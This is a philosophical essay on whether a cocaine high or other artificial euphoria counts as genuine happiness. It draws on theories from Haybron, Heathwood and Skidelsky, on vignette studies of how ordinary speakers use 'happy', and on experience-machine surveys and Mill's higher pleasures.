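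It is harder to say how Martin's propensities affect whether he counts as happy. Haybron compares a person's present mood to a ball on a line with hills and valleys, where the valleys are the moods the person tends to slide into. Someone with an anxiety disorder may feel relaxed after a massage, but the ball lies close to a deep valley. Haybron says that such a person can be happy in a reduced, "fragile" way, but that robust happiness also requires a disposition to stay in a good mood. By this reasoning, Martin is fragilely happy for half an hour, but unhappy on Saturday morning and over the year.

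Yet Haybron also says that depressed people in a temporary good mood remain depressed, and so unhappy, because of their propensity alone. It is not clear why the relaxed but anxious person should count as fragilely happy and the cheerful but depressed person as unhappy. Haybron says that present moods matter most and propensities are secondary, which favours calling Martin happy at the party. But if Martin is severely depressed, it might be better to say that he feels happy without being happy, which Haybron's theory explicitly allows.

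The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hill (2007), Klausen (2015) and Rossi (2018) among the philosophers who think mood propensities do not belong in the emotional state view. As Haybron describes this kind of objection, happiness consists in what is actually going on in someone's mind, and dispositions count at most as aspects of present moods and emotions. If that is right, Martin is simply happy until the drug wears off. Haybron, citing Hill, has conceded that the theory could replace the propensity with an unconscious mood that underlies it. This would make little difference in Martin's case, because he would still have a low mood beneath his elated one.

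Haybron replies that nobody thinks a depression has lifted because the patient is enjoying a pleasant evening. This is convincing about whether Martin is happy these days, but less so about whether he is happy at this moment. Heathwood suspects that Haybron is describing a lasting condition while the hedonists are describing a momentary one. If so, they may agree about Martin more than they appear to, since both could accept that he has a happy half-hour in an unhappy year.

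Another reason one might exclude the high is that it can mislead us about how someone's life is going. Haybron thinks we care about emotional condition partly because it is a convenient gauge of this. He illustrates the point with an imaginary security robot that goes on high alert after a break-in, so that staff can check its alert level to learn whether the warehouse is safe. Cocaine lifts Martin's mood although nothing in his life has improved, so his friends would be wrong to infer that he is doing well. But if someone tampers with the robot's settings to lower its alert level, the robot really is on low alert, however many burglars are in the building. Haybron says that if technology let people thrive emotionally in lives cut off from reality, we might no longer be able to use happiness as a gauge of well-being, but he does not say that such people would be unhappy.

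### The unknowing user

Suppose somebody puts cocaine in Ruth's drink at her daughter's wedding, and she feels elated and takes it for joy. In a short introduction to the subject, Heathwood distinguishes what happiness is from what causes it. If happiness is a state of mind, and Ruth is in the same state as a mother moved by the ceremony alone, the cocaine gives us no reason to call only one of them happy. A hedonist will count Ruth's elation as happiness, and so will an emotional state theorist if it is a genuine mood. If her life is otherwise going well, she may even be robustly happy.

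Skidelsky's theory is harder to apply because he ties happiness to belief. A woman can take pleasure in a glass of Château Lafite without knowing what the wine is, but to be happy *about* something, she must believe that it is the case and, if she is rational, that it is in some way good. His example is Mary, who is happy about the execution of the highwayman Dick Turpin. Her happiness disappears when she hears that he has escaped and another man has been hanged in his place, because it was based on a false belief.

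Ruth's case differs from Mary's. She believes that her daughter has married and that this is a good thing. Learning about the drink gives her no reason to doubt either belief, so she still has reason to be happy about the wedding, as she was at the time. If she was also happy that the ceremony had moved her so deeply, she has to give that up, because the drug may have supplied most of the feeling. The discovery changes how she explains the strength of her joy, but she doesn't have to conclude that she was never happy.

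Martin knows what he has taken, and may not believe that anything good has happened. On Skidelsky's account, he might be enjoying a feeling without being happy about anything. But Skidelsky also accepts that people can be in happy moods. Following the philosopher Peter Goldie, he understands a happy mood as a disposition to be happy about many things, or about things in general. Someone in such a mood warms to a dull old gentleman on the bus, and entertains the thought that life is good without strictly believing it. Martin seems to be in a happy mood in this sense, since he is delighted with guests he usually avoids. Skidelsky thinks that a person whose happy mood survives even a close friend's death is emotionally stunted or in denial. He is criticizing the mood as a response to events, and a person can deserve that criticism while still being in a happy mood.

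Heathwood excludes some of the high for a different reason. He defends a fourth theory, on which being happy that something is the case means warmly wanting it to be so while believing that it is. To handle the cracker example, he leaves out desires whose object is merely one's own present sensation. In his view, an unhappy man gets no happiness from solitary sex but gets a little when his baseball team does well, because he is happy *that* it did. Martin's enjoyment of the rush would therefore not count, but his being happy that his friends are with him would. His being happy that he is having the rush would also count, because its object is a fact about him, not the sensation itself. The same rule applies to Ruth, and whether either of them knows about the drug makes no direct difference.

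### Which exclusions are principled?

For happiness in the psychological sense, "It came from a drug" is a poor answer to the No True Scotsman charge. People who stopped calling Ruth happy only because they heard about her drink would have learned nothing new about how she felt. They could be consistent by also denying that wine at dinner ever makes anyone happy for an evening, but few people would go that far.

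Other grounds apply beyond cocaine, though they exclude less than the objector may want. The high is short, which is a good reason to say that Martin isn't happy this year, just as Peck's minute didn't make him happy that month. The comedown is a reason to say that Martin isn't happy on balance, as a hangover might be after a good party, but this reason doesn't apply to a drug without after-effects. If Haybron and Heathwood are right about the cracker, the bodily rush doesn't count either. That leaves the elated mood, which a defender of Haybron's propensities can call fragile, as he would the calm after a massage.

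There are two principled ways to deny that Martin is happy even during the half-hour. An objector can hold that happiness is a standing satisfaction with one's life, which Martin lacks, or that a strong enough tendency to low moods makes a person unhappy whatever he is feeling now. Philosophers have defended both views using cases unrelated to cocaine, so an objector who already held one of them would not be redefining "happiness" to save his claim.

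Neither view helps him much against Yudkowsky's original example of permanently rewired brains. If the rewiring gave people only an endless pleasant sensation, Haybron could still deny that they were happy. But if it also left them cheerful, disposed to remain so, and satisfied with their lives whenever they thought about them, they would be happy on all three theories. Anyone who still opposed the rewiring would need an objection other than that the people weren't happy in the psychological sense.

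## Would ordinary speakers call it happiness?

Yudkowsky's 2008 charge rests partly on a guess about how people would use the word "happiness" on another occasion. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such usage by giving people a short story (a vignette) about someone's life and feelings and asking how far they agree that the person is happy. The best-known experiments vary how morally good the person is, not what causes the feelings. They are still relevant to cocaine because they test whether people refuse to call someone happy when they disapprove of that person's good feelings, which is what Yudkowsky accuses the objector of doing.

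### The same feelings in good and bad people

One vignette describes Sarah, a nurse in a children's hospital. She feels good almost every day, is rarely sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version, this is because she gives sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears. In the other, it is because she poisons them with vitamins that contain pesticide.

In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) used this story and two others, about a janitor and an uncle. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the person was happy, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.34 among those who read about a good person and 5.44 among those who read about a bad one, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). The researchers excluded anyone who did not accept that the person felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied with life. The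 gap was about as large among other participants, who read both versions of a story and could see that only the person's morality differed. Academics who study happiness also rated the good person as happier, although researchers in their field usually define happiness as purely psychological.

In an experiment by Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011), participants' judgments of whether a person was happy depended on her morals. *The Good in Happiness* (Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, 2014) summarises the experiment. Some participants read about Maria, who enjoys her life and is satisfied with it. They tended to call her happy if she was working hard to raise her family, but not if she was doing whatever it took to climb the social ladder in Los Angeles. Other participants read that Maria was dissatisfied and full of regret, and they agreed that she was *unhappy* whichever life she led.

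Readers' own moral views also affect their answers. In another of the 2014 experiments, participants all read the same story about Bruce, a gay man with a religious upbringing who has begun seeing another man and occasionally feels a little guilty. Those who thought his way of life immoral rated his happiness at 3.83, while the others rated it at 5.02. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much distress they thought he felt. A story about cocaine might divide readers similarly, since some people think taking it is wrong and others think it is merely unwise.

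Phillips and colleagues also varied what the nurse believed she was doing separately from what she actually did. Only her belief significantly affected whether people called her happy. If she meant to help, people still called her happy even in a version where scientists discovered, ten years after her death, that her medicine had made some children sicker. This suggests people would also call Ruth happy despite her spiked drink, because she thinks she is simply enjoying the wedding.

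The 2014 paper derives a theory of the ordinary concept from these results. According to this theory, happy people have pleasant states of mind that are not morally wrong for them to have, given the lives they believe they are leading. The poisoner fails this test because nobody should take satisfaction in poisoning children. The pleasure of eating ice cream passes because nothing is wrong with it. Martin's half-hour at the party probably passes too. Someone might blame him for buying cocaine, but it is harder to argue that he ought not to feel cheerful among his friends.

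### Reluctance to call bad people happy

If people refuse to call the poisoner happy because they don't want to grant her anything good, they should be more willing to call her happy once they think less of happiness. Phillips and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing participants a short video lecture that linked happiness either to creativity and good health or to selfishness, discrimination and poor health. The negative lecture lowered agreement that happiness is a good thing from 6.69 to 5.23, but it did not detectably change how much morality affected ratings of happiness.

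This is some evidence, though not strong, against Yudkowsky's suspicion that people narrow the word to keep happiness looking good. Even after the discouraging lecture, participants mostly agreed that happiness was good, so the motive was weaker but still present. With 117 participants, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest change.

The same researchers asked some participants whether the person "feels good" and others whether the person "is happy". Morally good and bad people received almost identical ratings for feeling good (6.60 and 6.57), but the bad people received lower ratings for being happy (5.87, compared with 6.59). This suggests that participants didn't rate bad people as less happy just because they took bad conduct as a sign of bad feelings.

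They then compared moral differences with differences in circumstances, such as wealth, a comfortable job or an exciting place to live. Some participants read only about the person's life, while others also read that the person felt good and was satisfied. The figures are average agreement that the person is happy.

| What differs between the lives | Better life, feelings not stated | Worse life, feelings not stated | Better life, good feelings stated | Worse life, good feelings stated |
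|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.65 | 2.20 | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| Circumstances | 5.76 | 2.57 | 6.49 | 6.20 |

Poverty and a terrible job made people doubt that someone was happy, but the doubt mostly disappeared when they learned that he felt good and was satisfied. A moral difference still affected their judgments. Martin feels good only for half an hour on Fridays. If he felt good nearly every day and was satisfied with his life, this evidence suggests that his failed business and broken marriage would not stop people from calling him happy, because they are misfortunes rather than moral wrongs.

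### The hidden-distress reply

In the working paper *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) argue that morality plays little or no part in what most people mean by "happy". They point out that the bad person's average of 5.44 is well above the midpoint of the scale. Participants called the poisoner happy, only somewhat less so than the good nurse. Ratings would have to be much lower to show that ordinary usage supports philosophers such as Plato, who held that a wicked person cannot be happy at all.

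Averages can also hide differences between people. Kneer and Haybron re-examined the answers of participants who had read both versions of a story and found that 67 percent had given the good and the bad person the same rating. About 80 percent did so for the nurse, but only half for the uncle, who rapes his niece in the bad version. Many written explanations for lower ratings mention illness or delusion. One participant called the uncle "a very sick person", and another suspected that he was battling inner demons.

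The janitor's story comes closest to the subject of drugs. In the bad version, he steals from students' lockers to buy alcohol, which is much less wicked than poisoning children. Yet only about 60 percent of participants rated him as happy as the good janitor, and several said his drinking made them doubt he was happy. One happiness expert compared him to drug addicts who say they are happy but decide, once sober, that they were "fooling themselves at the time". These participants assumed that a man who steals to drink is miserable underneath; they weren't objecting that alcohol is an artificial source of pleasure. But these few remarks about an alcoholic don't show what people would say about someone who uses cocaine occasionally and isn't addicted.

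Kneer and Haybron then wrote stories in which hidden distress seemed less likely. In one, a plantation owner in the American South of the early 1800s keeps slaves in harsh conditions, as his neighbours do, and pays little attention to their fate. He is cheerful, untroubled and sleeps well. Participants compared him with a doctor who has the same comforts and peace of mind. A second story contrasted a warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and the bad man equally happy, and the bad men's average rating was close to 6. When the researchers asked outright whether calling Mary happy implies that she is a good person, about four in five answered that it refers only to her state of mind.

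The wording may have raised the slaveholder's rating slightly, because the slaveholder "takes great pleasure in everyday activities", while the doctor only "takes pleasure in many everyday activities". In the video-lecture experiment, the bad person's average was 3.88, just below the midpoint, which Kneer and Haybron don't discuss. But the researchers in that experiment did not exclude participants who doubted that the person felt good, so some low ratings may have come from readers who rejected the description.

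Phillips and colleagues can reply that their participants said the bad people felt as good as the good ones. Kneer and Haybron can answer that someone may feel good most of the time and yet be troubled. They cite earlier work suggesting that people are willing to call someone unhappy who mostly feels fine but is prone to break down in tears in the occasional quiet moment. Asking whether someone feels good might miss such distress. Kneer and Haybron's explanation fits the written comments well, and most people do seem to use "happy" without a moral condition. But between a fifth and a third of participants gave the bad person a different rating, and hidden distress may not explain all of their answers.

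### Being happy and having a good life

Someone who says a drug user isn't happy may mean that the user's life isn't going well. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) asked 283 people about the plantation, the warrior and a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. For each story, participants judged whether the good man and the bad man were happy, were doing well and led good lives.

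Immorality had fairly small effects on ratings of being happy (d = 0.36) and doing well (d = 0.43), and both effects came from about a quarter of participants. It had a much larger effect on ratings of "leads a good life" (d = 1.02), and only about a third of participants rated the two men's lives as equally good. Participants rated the bad men's lives near the middle of the scale, although they rated the men's characters near the bottom. Kneer and Haybron conclude that when most people speak of a good life, they consider both how well someone is doing and how well he behaves.

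"He's happy, but what a life" is therefore an ordinary thing to say, and people can say it about a contented drug user without denying that he is happy. The experiment doesn't show how many people would say it about a drug user, because the bad men were cruel or indifferent to others, and a drug user may harm nobody.

In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), Kneer and Haybron varied what happens to people instead of how they behave. They report that "happy", "doing well" and "good life" all depended far more on people's inner states than on their outer conditions. Outer conditions, such as whether someone's friends or family are deceiving him, had some influence on "doing well" and "good life" but little on "happy". If people treat a spiked drink as an outer condition, like a betrayal the victim never discovers, they should say Ruth is happy.

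### From the vignettes to cocaine

The results from the moral vignettes show that disapproval can lower ratings of happiness, though many people who disapprove of someone's conduct still call that person happy. They don't show whether people would refuse to call a feeling happiness because a drug produced it, since no character is on cocaine and the characters usually feel good for ordinary reasons, such as family life or work.

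The vignettes also describe lasting conditions, so Sarah is more like the permanently rewired people described in 2008 than like Martin on a Friday night. If most people ignore the nurse's crimes when judging her happiness, they may also ignore surgery. But readers who suspect that a poisoner is secretly troubled might suspect the same of someone with a brain altered by a machine.

For a short high, duration may matter more than morality. *Not more than a feeling* (Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, 2022) reports two studies in which participants judged someone happy if and only if the person was described as feeling good most of the time. Martin isn't happy by that standard, but the participants were judging a person, whereas Yudkowsky asked about the feeling.

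The words "true" and "real" complicate the question. Phillips and colleagues suggest that "happy" may have two senses, as "scientist" does. A physics professor who runs experiments but has no interest in the truth is a scientist in one sense, though people also tend to say that she isn't truly one. If "happy" works the same way, someone who says that cocaine users aren't truly happy may be using an established second sense of the word rather than inventing one when challenged. The evidence is mixed, since Phillips and colleagues had earlier cited an unpublished study in which "happiness" did not behave like words of this kind.

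A direct test of Yudkowsky's 2008 charge would describe to participants the same elated feeling with different causes, such as a wedding, cocaine taken knowingly and cocaine slipped into a drink. Half of them would first read about a plan to rewire everybody's brain. If only those who hadn't read about the plan called the cocaine feeling happiness, Yudkowsky would be right about the participants. If neither group called it happiness, they would have a settled view that drug-induced feelings don't count. The test would measure how people use the word "happiness", unlike surveys that ask whether they would take a pill or enter an experience machine.

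### What usage leaves open

Even a clear result would not settle what happiness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what the word means from what happiness itself is. Phillips and colleagues accept that ordinary beliefs about physics are no reason to revise physics, because experiments provide much better evidence. They think happiness may be different, partly because philosophers already appeal to ordinary understanding when they argue about it. They also note that people care about happiness as they ordinarily understand it, so a theorist who defines it differently has to explain why anyone should care about happiness in that sense.

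Haybron (2003), in *What do we want from a theory of happiness?*, rejects conceptual analysis as a method but says that a theory should respect the practical interests people have when they talk about happiness. An ordinary concept could serve those interests badly. If "happier" sometimes meant "feels better" and sometimes "is a better person", a parent told that one child was happier than another would not know which of them needed cheering up.

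How people use the word "happy" also doesn't show what is worth promoting. In Kneer and Haybron's experiment, most participants rated the slaveholder exactly as happy as the doctor. They could also believe, without contradiction, that an official charged with making people happier should do nothing to protect the slaveholder's contentment, since it depends on his paying little attention to the people he owns.

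## If a drug did no harm, would anything be missing?

Many objections to cocaine concern its harms, such as the comedown, dependence and damage to health. These harms don't show that the high itself isn't genuine happiness. Suppose chemists make a version of cocaine that causes no comedown, craving, tolerance or illness, and a clinic gives it away. Martin takes it on Friday and wakes on Saturday feeling just as he would have felt anyway. If something is still wrong, the problem must be with the happiness itself or with what it leaves out.

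Hedonists about well-being think nothing would be missing. In their view, the half-hour on the drug benefits Martin as much as an equally pleasant half-hour with an old friend. They can agree with critics of real cocaine but not with critics of the harmless drug, so the harmless drug is a better test of their view.

Whether a drug is harmless depends partly on what counts as harm. A man who can feel superb whenever he likes may stop looking for work, or fail to notice that his sister no longer calls. Hedonists count this as harm only if somebody ends up with less pleasure, while their critics may count it as harm anyway. It also matters how much of a life the drug replaces. Someone might think that nothing is missing if it adds a pleasant half-hour to a life that otherwise goes on as before, but that almost everything is missing if it takes the place of most of that life.

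### Soma

The best-known drug of this kind in fiction is soma, from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). Citizens of a future world state take it when they feel upset or bored, and it gives them hours of bliss without a hangover. Most readers find their society appalling, but that doesn't show that the happiness is fake, because there is also the state's control over its citizens to object to. The state breeds them for castes and conditions them from infancy, and its police spray soma over a crowd to stop a riot. A government that kept people docile with superb free concerts would deserve much the same criticism, even if the audience really enjoyed the music.

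Soma isn't quite harmless in the novel either. Linda takes it almost continuously and soon dies, as her doctor expected. To use soma as a test, we have to imagine people choosing to take safe doses in a decent society. Much of the horror then disappears. The objection that remains is clearest in an argument between John, who grew up outside the world state, and Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers. Mond admits that the state has given up great art and free scientific research to keep people happy and society stable. John claims the right to be unhappy. His main complaint is that the citizens have given up too much for their happiness, not that they only seem happy.

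### The pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky described a simpler case in his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the year before he asked about cocaine. The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but he would not willingly take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that actual research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be true and said that was why he would make sure never to take them.

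His reason is that he values the discovery as well as the joy. He does not think discoveries or works of art have value when nobody experiences them, such as beautiful pictures produced by a screensaver in a closed room. But he thinks joy without a discovery also lacks full value, so the pill supplies only half of what he wants. He also cares whether people reach their state of mind by their own efforts or because some outside power arranged it, even if they never find out. He would refuse to enter a simulated world even if he could take another pill to forget entering it.

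Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people who took the pills would be happy, but he thinks happiness isn't the only thing worth wanting. The objector of 2008 could have opposed the rewired brains for the same reason, without redefining "happiness".

Yudkowsky argues that even if discoveries make scientists happy, happiness may not be their only reason for pursuing them, because a welcome consequence of an act need not be its only purpose. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he feels less pain, but that may not be his most important reason for taking it. To show that people value only happiness, one would have to show that it is their only aim in every decision, not just one aim or even the main one. This is a good defence of caring about discovery for its own sake, but it doesn't show that making a discovery is good *for the scientist*. She might care about the truth even when pursuing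 it makes her worse off, as a parent might care about a child.

A reader of the essay doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would look for the accomplishment and find none. His doubt shows that Stock's proposal is ambiguous about whether the pill would change the user's beliefs. If it makes a chemist believe that she has found a new antibiotic, it deceives her, and one could object to it for that reason. If it leaves her beliefs alone, that objection doesn't apply. She feels triumphant with nothing to be triumphant about, which is closer to Martin's high.

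### Nozick's experience machine

The most famous argument about artificial happiness comes from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, you would believe that it was all really happening. Nobody outside would need your help, because everyone else could plug in too.

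Nozick expects us to refuse. We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. If only how our lives feel from the inside mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that made them feel better than they otherwise would.
2. The experience machine would make our lives feel better than they otherwise would.
3. We would refuse it, and we have reason to.
4. So something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

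An argument against hedonism about well-being needs two further steps:

5. The best explanation of why contact with reality matters to so many people is that it is good for them in itself.
6. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for a person in itself.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, an appeal to the best explanation is more convincing here than a deduction, because what most people value need not be valuable. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't may not be mistaken. Anyone with a better explanation of why people refuse can therefore challenge the fifth step.

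Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. First, we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. Second, we care what sort of people we are, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Third, we want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made. He thinks this last desire explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as "mere local experience machines" and others as avenues to a deeper reality. He doesn't say which side is right, but few people claim that cocaine reveals a deeper reality, so "local experience machine" suits it better.

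In *The Examined Life* (1989), he returned to the machine and specified that the choice was for the rest of your life. He wasn't ruling out shorter visits, which might teach you something or give pleasures that would be "quite acceptable in limited doses". So his argument gives us no reason to object to an occasional half-hour high that does no harm. He argues that there is more to life than feeling happy, but he doesn't deny that people could be happy in the machine.

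### How a euphoric drug differs from the machine

The machine works by making people believe false things, which a euphoric drug need not do. Martin knows he is at a party, he has taken something, and his business has failed. Real cocaine may make him overrate his wit, but we can suppose that the harmless version doesn't.

Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine therefore have little force against the drug. Martin is really talking to his friends, not just having the experience of it. He can be kind to a guest whom everyone else avoids, so he is still a particular kind of person. He has as much contact with reality as he had an hour earlier. Nozick's reasons would apply only if the drug led him to stop doing things, for instance because lying on the sofa now felt as good as finding a job.

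Even so, his feelings no longer match his situation. Whether feelings ought to fit their causes is a separate question from whether they are happy, and a person can think they should fit without caring much about machines and tanks.

### What people choose

Nozick relied on his readers to agree that they would refuse. Philosophers have since asked people, mostly students and paid online volunteers. Dan Weijers surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (about 84 percent) preferred reality.

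This agrees with Nozick's prediction, but the students' explanations give his argument less support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused did not accept part of the scenario. Some, for instance, worried that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, or said that coming out every two years would be depressing. None of these answers shows that the students thought reality was good for them in itself.

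#### People who are already in the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far inside an experience machine. They could stay, or leave for a real life that he described differently to different groups of 24 students.

| Real life outside the machine | Chose to stay in the machine |
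|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| No description | 46% |
| No description except that it is not at all like their life so far | 59% |

De Brigard reasoned that if people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should want to leave it if they were already inside. But many people who imagine being inside want to stay. He suggests that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, explains both choices. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

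But this explanation doesn't easily explain why about half of the group who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave. Status quo bias should have kept them where they were, and nobody had promised them more pleasure outside. They may have valued reality, or they may have been curious. The prison result shows only that most people won't accept misery for the sake of reality. The groups were also small, and the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving the machine meant losing every relationship the students thought they had.

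#### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. In one of his scenarios, a stranger learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and participants say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 percent recommended the machine, compared with the 16 percent who would plug into Nozick's machine.

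Weijers's workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), break this difference of about 40 percentage points into parts. Removing distractions from the story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past spent partly in the machine and partly in reality added another 12. Only the last change directly removes the status quo, although choosing for someone else may also weaken status quo bias. In the earlier paper, Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

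Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris also gets a much more enjoyable life by choosing the machine. People who recommend it might think that reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose real life.

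The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", the answer a hedonist would want to give, but Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said either life would do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a better objection. If the two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness, so even someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose it in case they are wrong. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people think reality might be worth something, but not that they think it is worth much.

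Stevenson (2018) says in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists infer from results like Weijers's that there is no widespread intuition against their view. The evidence as a whole is not enough to support this inference, since people seem to give some weight to reality, though much more to pleasure.

#### Family and friends

Later surveys suggest that people value reality in large part for the other people in it. Weijers's 2018 slides describe a new version of the machine, which also frees its users from illness and disability. Of 140 American online volunteers, 42 percent said accepting a permanent place would be best for them. Another 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted. Of this group, 68 percent said they should accept.

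People who had often felt depressed in the past week were more likely to favour the machine in the first version, as we might expect if they were comparing it with their own lives. Weijers warns that this could be a chance finding, because he tested many personal traits without correcting for the number of tests. The effect of family and friends is much clearer. Concern for them is one of people's main reasons for avoiding the machine, but it gives no reason to avoid the harmless drug, since Martin can take it and still ring his sister the next morning.

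#### A pill instead of a machine

In experiments by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 percent of participants would enter the machine, but 53 percent would take an "experience pill" that gave them pleasant experiences. For a pill that improved people's overall functioning, the figure was 89 percent.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the experience pill to amphetamines or cocaine, because it changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. It argues that responses to the pill therefore can't show whether people value reality. The same feature makes the pill more like the harmless drug than the machine is. Nearly half the participants refused the pill, even though it would not have trapped them in an illusion. A general dislike of pills can't easily explain this, since almost everyone accepted the pill for better functioning. Those who accepted that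 pill may have wanted to be more capable and not just to feel better, though they may also have expected that being more capable would make them feel better.

Kelly Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a world where every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual reality. Only 5.3 percent thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Of these experiments, hers is the closest to the rewired brains of 2008. But she asked about the future of the world, and someone might reject that future while believing everyone in it would be well off. Some participants may also have pictured boredom or squalor, which a constant high would rule out.

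Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers' training protects them from such mistakes and found evidence that it doesn't. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of laypeople either resisted the terms of the story or added to it. This weakens any appeal to the many philosophers who have treated Nozick's example as a decisive refutation of hedonism.

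### Can people refuse what is good for them?

Hedonists can also reply that people sometimes want things that are not good for them. This reply would work even if everyone refused the machine for exactly the reasons Nozick gives. Hawkins (2016), who is not a hedonist, says in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that she would refuse because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and that she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. Her refusal is therefore compatible with the view that only experiences affect her well-being.

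This reply shows that Nozick's fifth step isn't secure, but it has drawbacks for hedonists. If they set aside what people want whenever it conflicts with their theory, they need some other evidence that only pleasure is good for us. They also concede that a sensible person may care about more than her own well-being. Someone who objects to a life on the harmless drug can then say that such a life lacks something worth having, even if the person living it is no worse off.

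In 2000, Matthew Silverstein went further, arguing that the desire for pleasure lies behind all our other desires, including the desire to stay in reality. We want real friends because having them has given us pleasure, and we go on wanting them even when a machine would please us more. If so, our refusal to use the machine is a by-product of pursuing pleasure, and it isn't evidence that anything else is good for us.

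The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who refuse the machine appear to choose less pleasure over more, so Silverstein has to explain their choice by unconscious motives that nobody has demonstrated. The research on wanting and liking also raises a problem. If the brain can produce a strong desire for something without pleasure, as it did in the rats that kept returning to the shock rod, then pleasure doesn't shape every desire. But the same findings help hedonists somewhat, because they show that a desire can be a poor guide to what is good for the one who has it.

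Roger Crisp, a prominent hedonist, asks us to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, rather than asking which we would choose. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. In the other, she has the same experiences inside a machine but does none of these things. A hedonist must say that the lives are equally good for her, but most of us feel that they aren't.

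Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think this feeling confuses what is good for a person with what is good for the world. The real novelist and scientist benefits others, so we admire her life more and mistake our admiration for a judgement about her well-being. This is plausible for a discovery that saves lives, but less plausible when we compare a woman who has climbed a remote mountain alone with one who only thinks she has, since neither helps anyone else. A hedonist could still say that people who cared about real achievements usually fared better than people content to imagine them, and that we have inherited or learned their attitude even though it is mistaken.

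Crisp's comparison gives a milder result when applied to drugs. Two mothers might feel the same elation at their daughters' weddings, one because the ceremony moved her and the other, like Ruth, partly because of what she drank. Both really see their daughters marry. Someone may still prefer the first mother's afternoon, but the difference seems small compared with the difference between having a daughter and only seeming to have one.

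### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill, the English utilitarian, gave hedonists a way to rank the drug low without denying that it makes people happy. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, but held that some pleasures are better in quality than others. This is why he thought it better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". To compare two pleasures, he proposed asking people who know both. The higher pleasure is the one they clearly prefer, even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give up for any amount of the other.

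A follower of Mill can therefore say that Martin's high is a real pleasure, and so a part of happiness, but a lower one than the pleasure of a good conversation. This avoids the No True Scotsman charge, because it ranks the high without excluding it. But suitable judges are hard to find. Plenty of people know both cocaine and good conversation, and some keep choosing cocaine. Mill thought that people who choose lower pleasures have often lost their capacity for higher ones. We could now add that craving can make people choose a drug out of proportion to their enjoyment of it. But if the drug is harmless and causes no craving, this explanation doesn't apply, and Mill would have to accept whatever its users preferred.

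Nozick doubts that anyone has adequately stated Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. He says that even if someone did, we would still need to know how much higher the higher pleasures are, and whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one. He also points out that the distinction only grades pleasures and doesn't allow anything other than pleasure to matter.

Stock's pill turns this last point into a dilemma. Suppose the pill gives a feeling indistinguishable from a scientist's joy. If pleasures are higher because of how they feel, the pill gives a higher pleasure, and Mill has no grounds to object to it. If they are higher because the person is really using her mind to find something out, then two experiences can feel identical and differ in value. Many would welcome that conclusion, but a hedonist who accepts it concedes that something besides the feeling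 matters.

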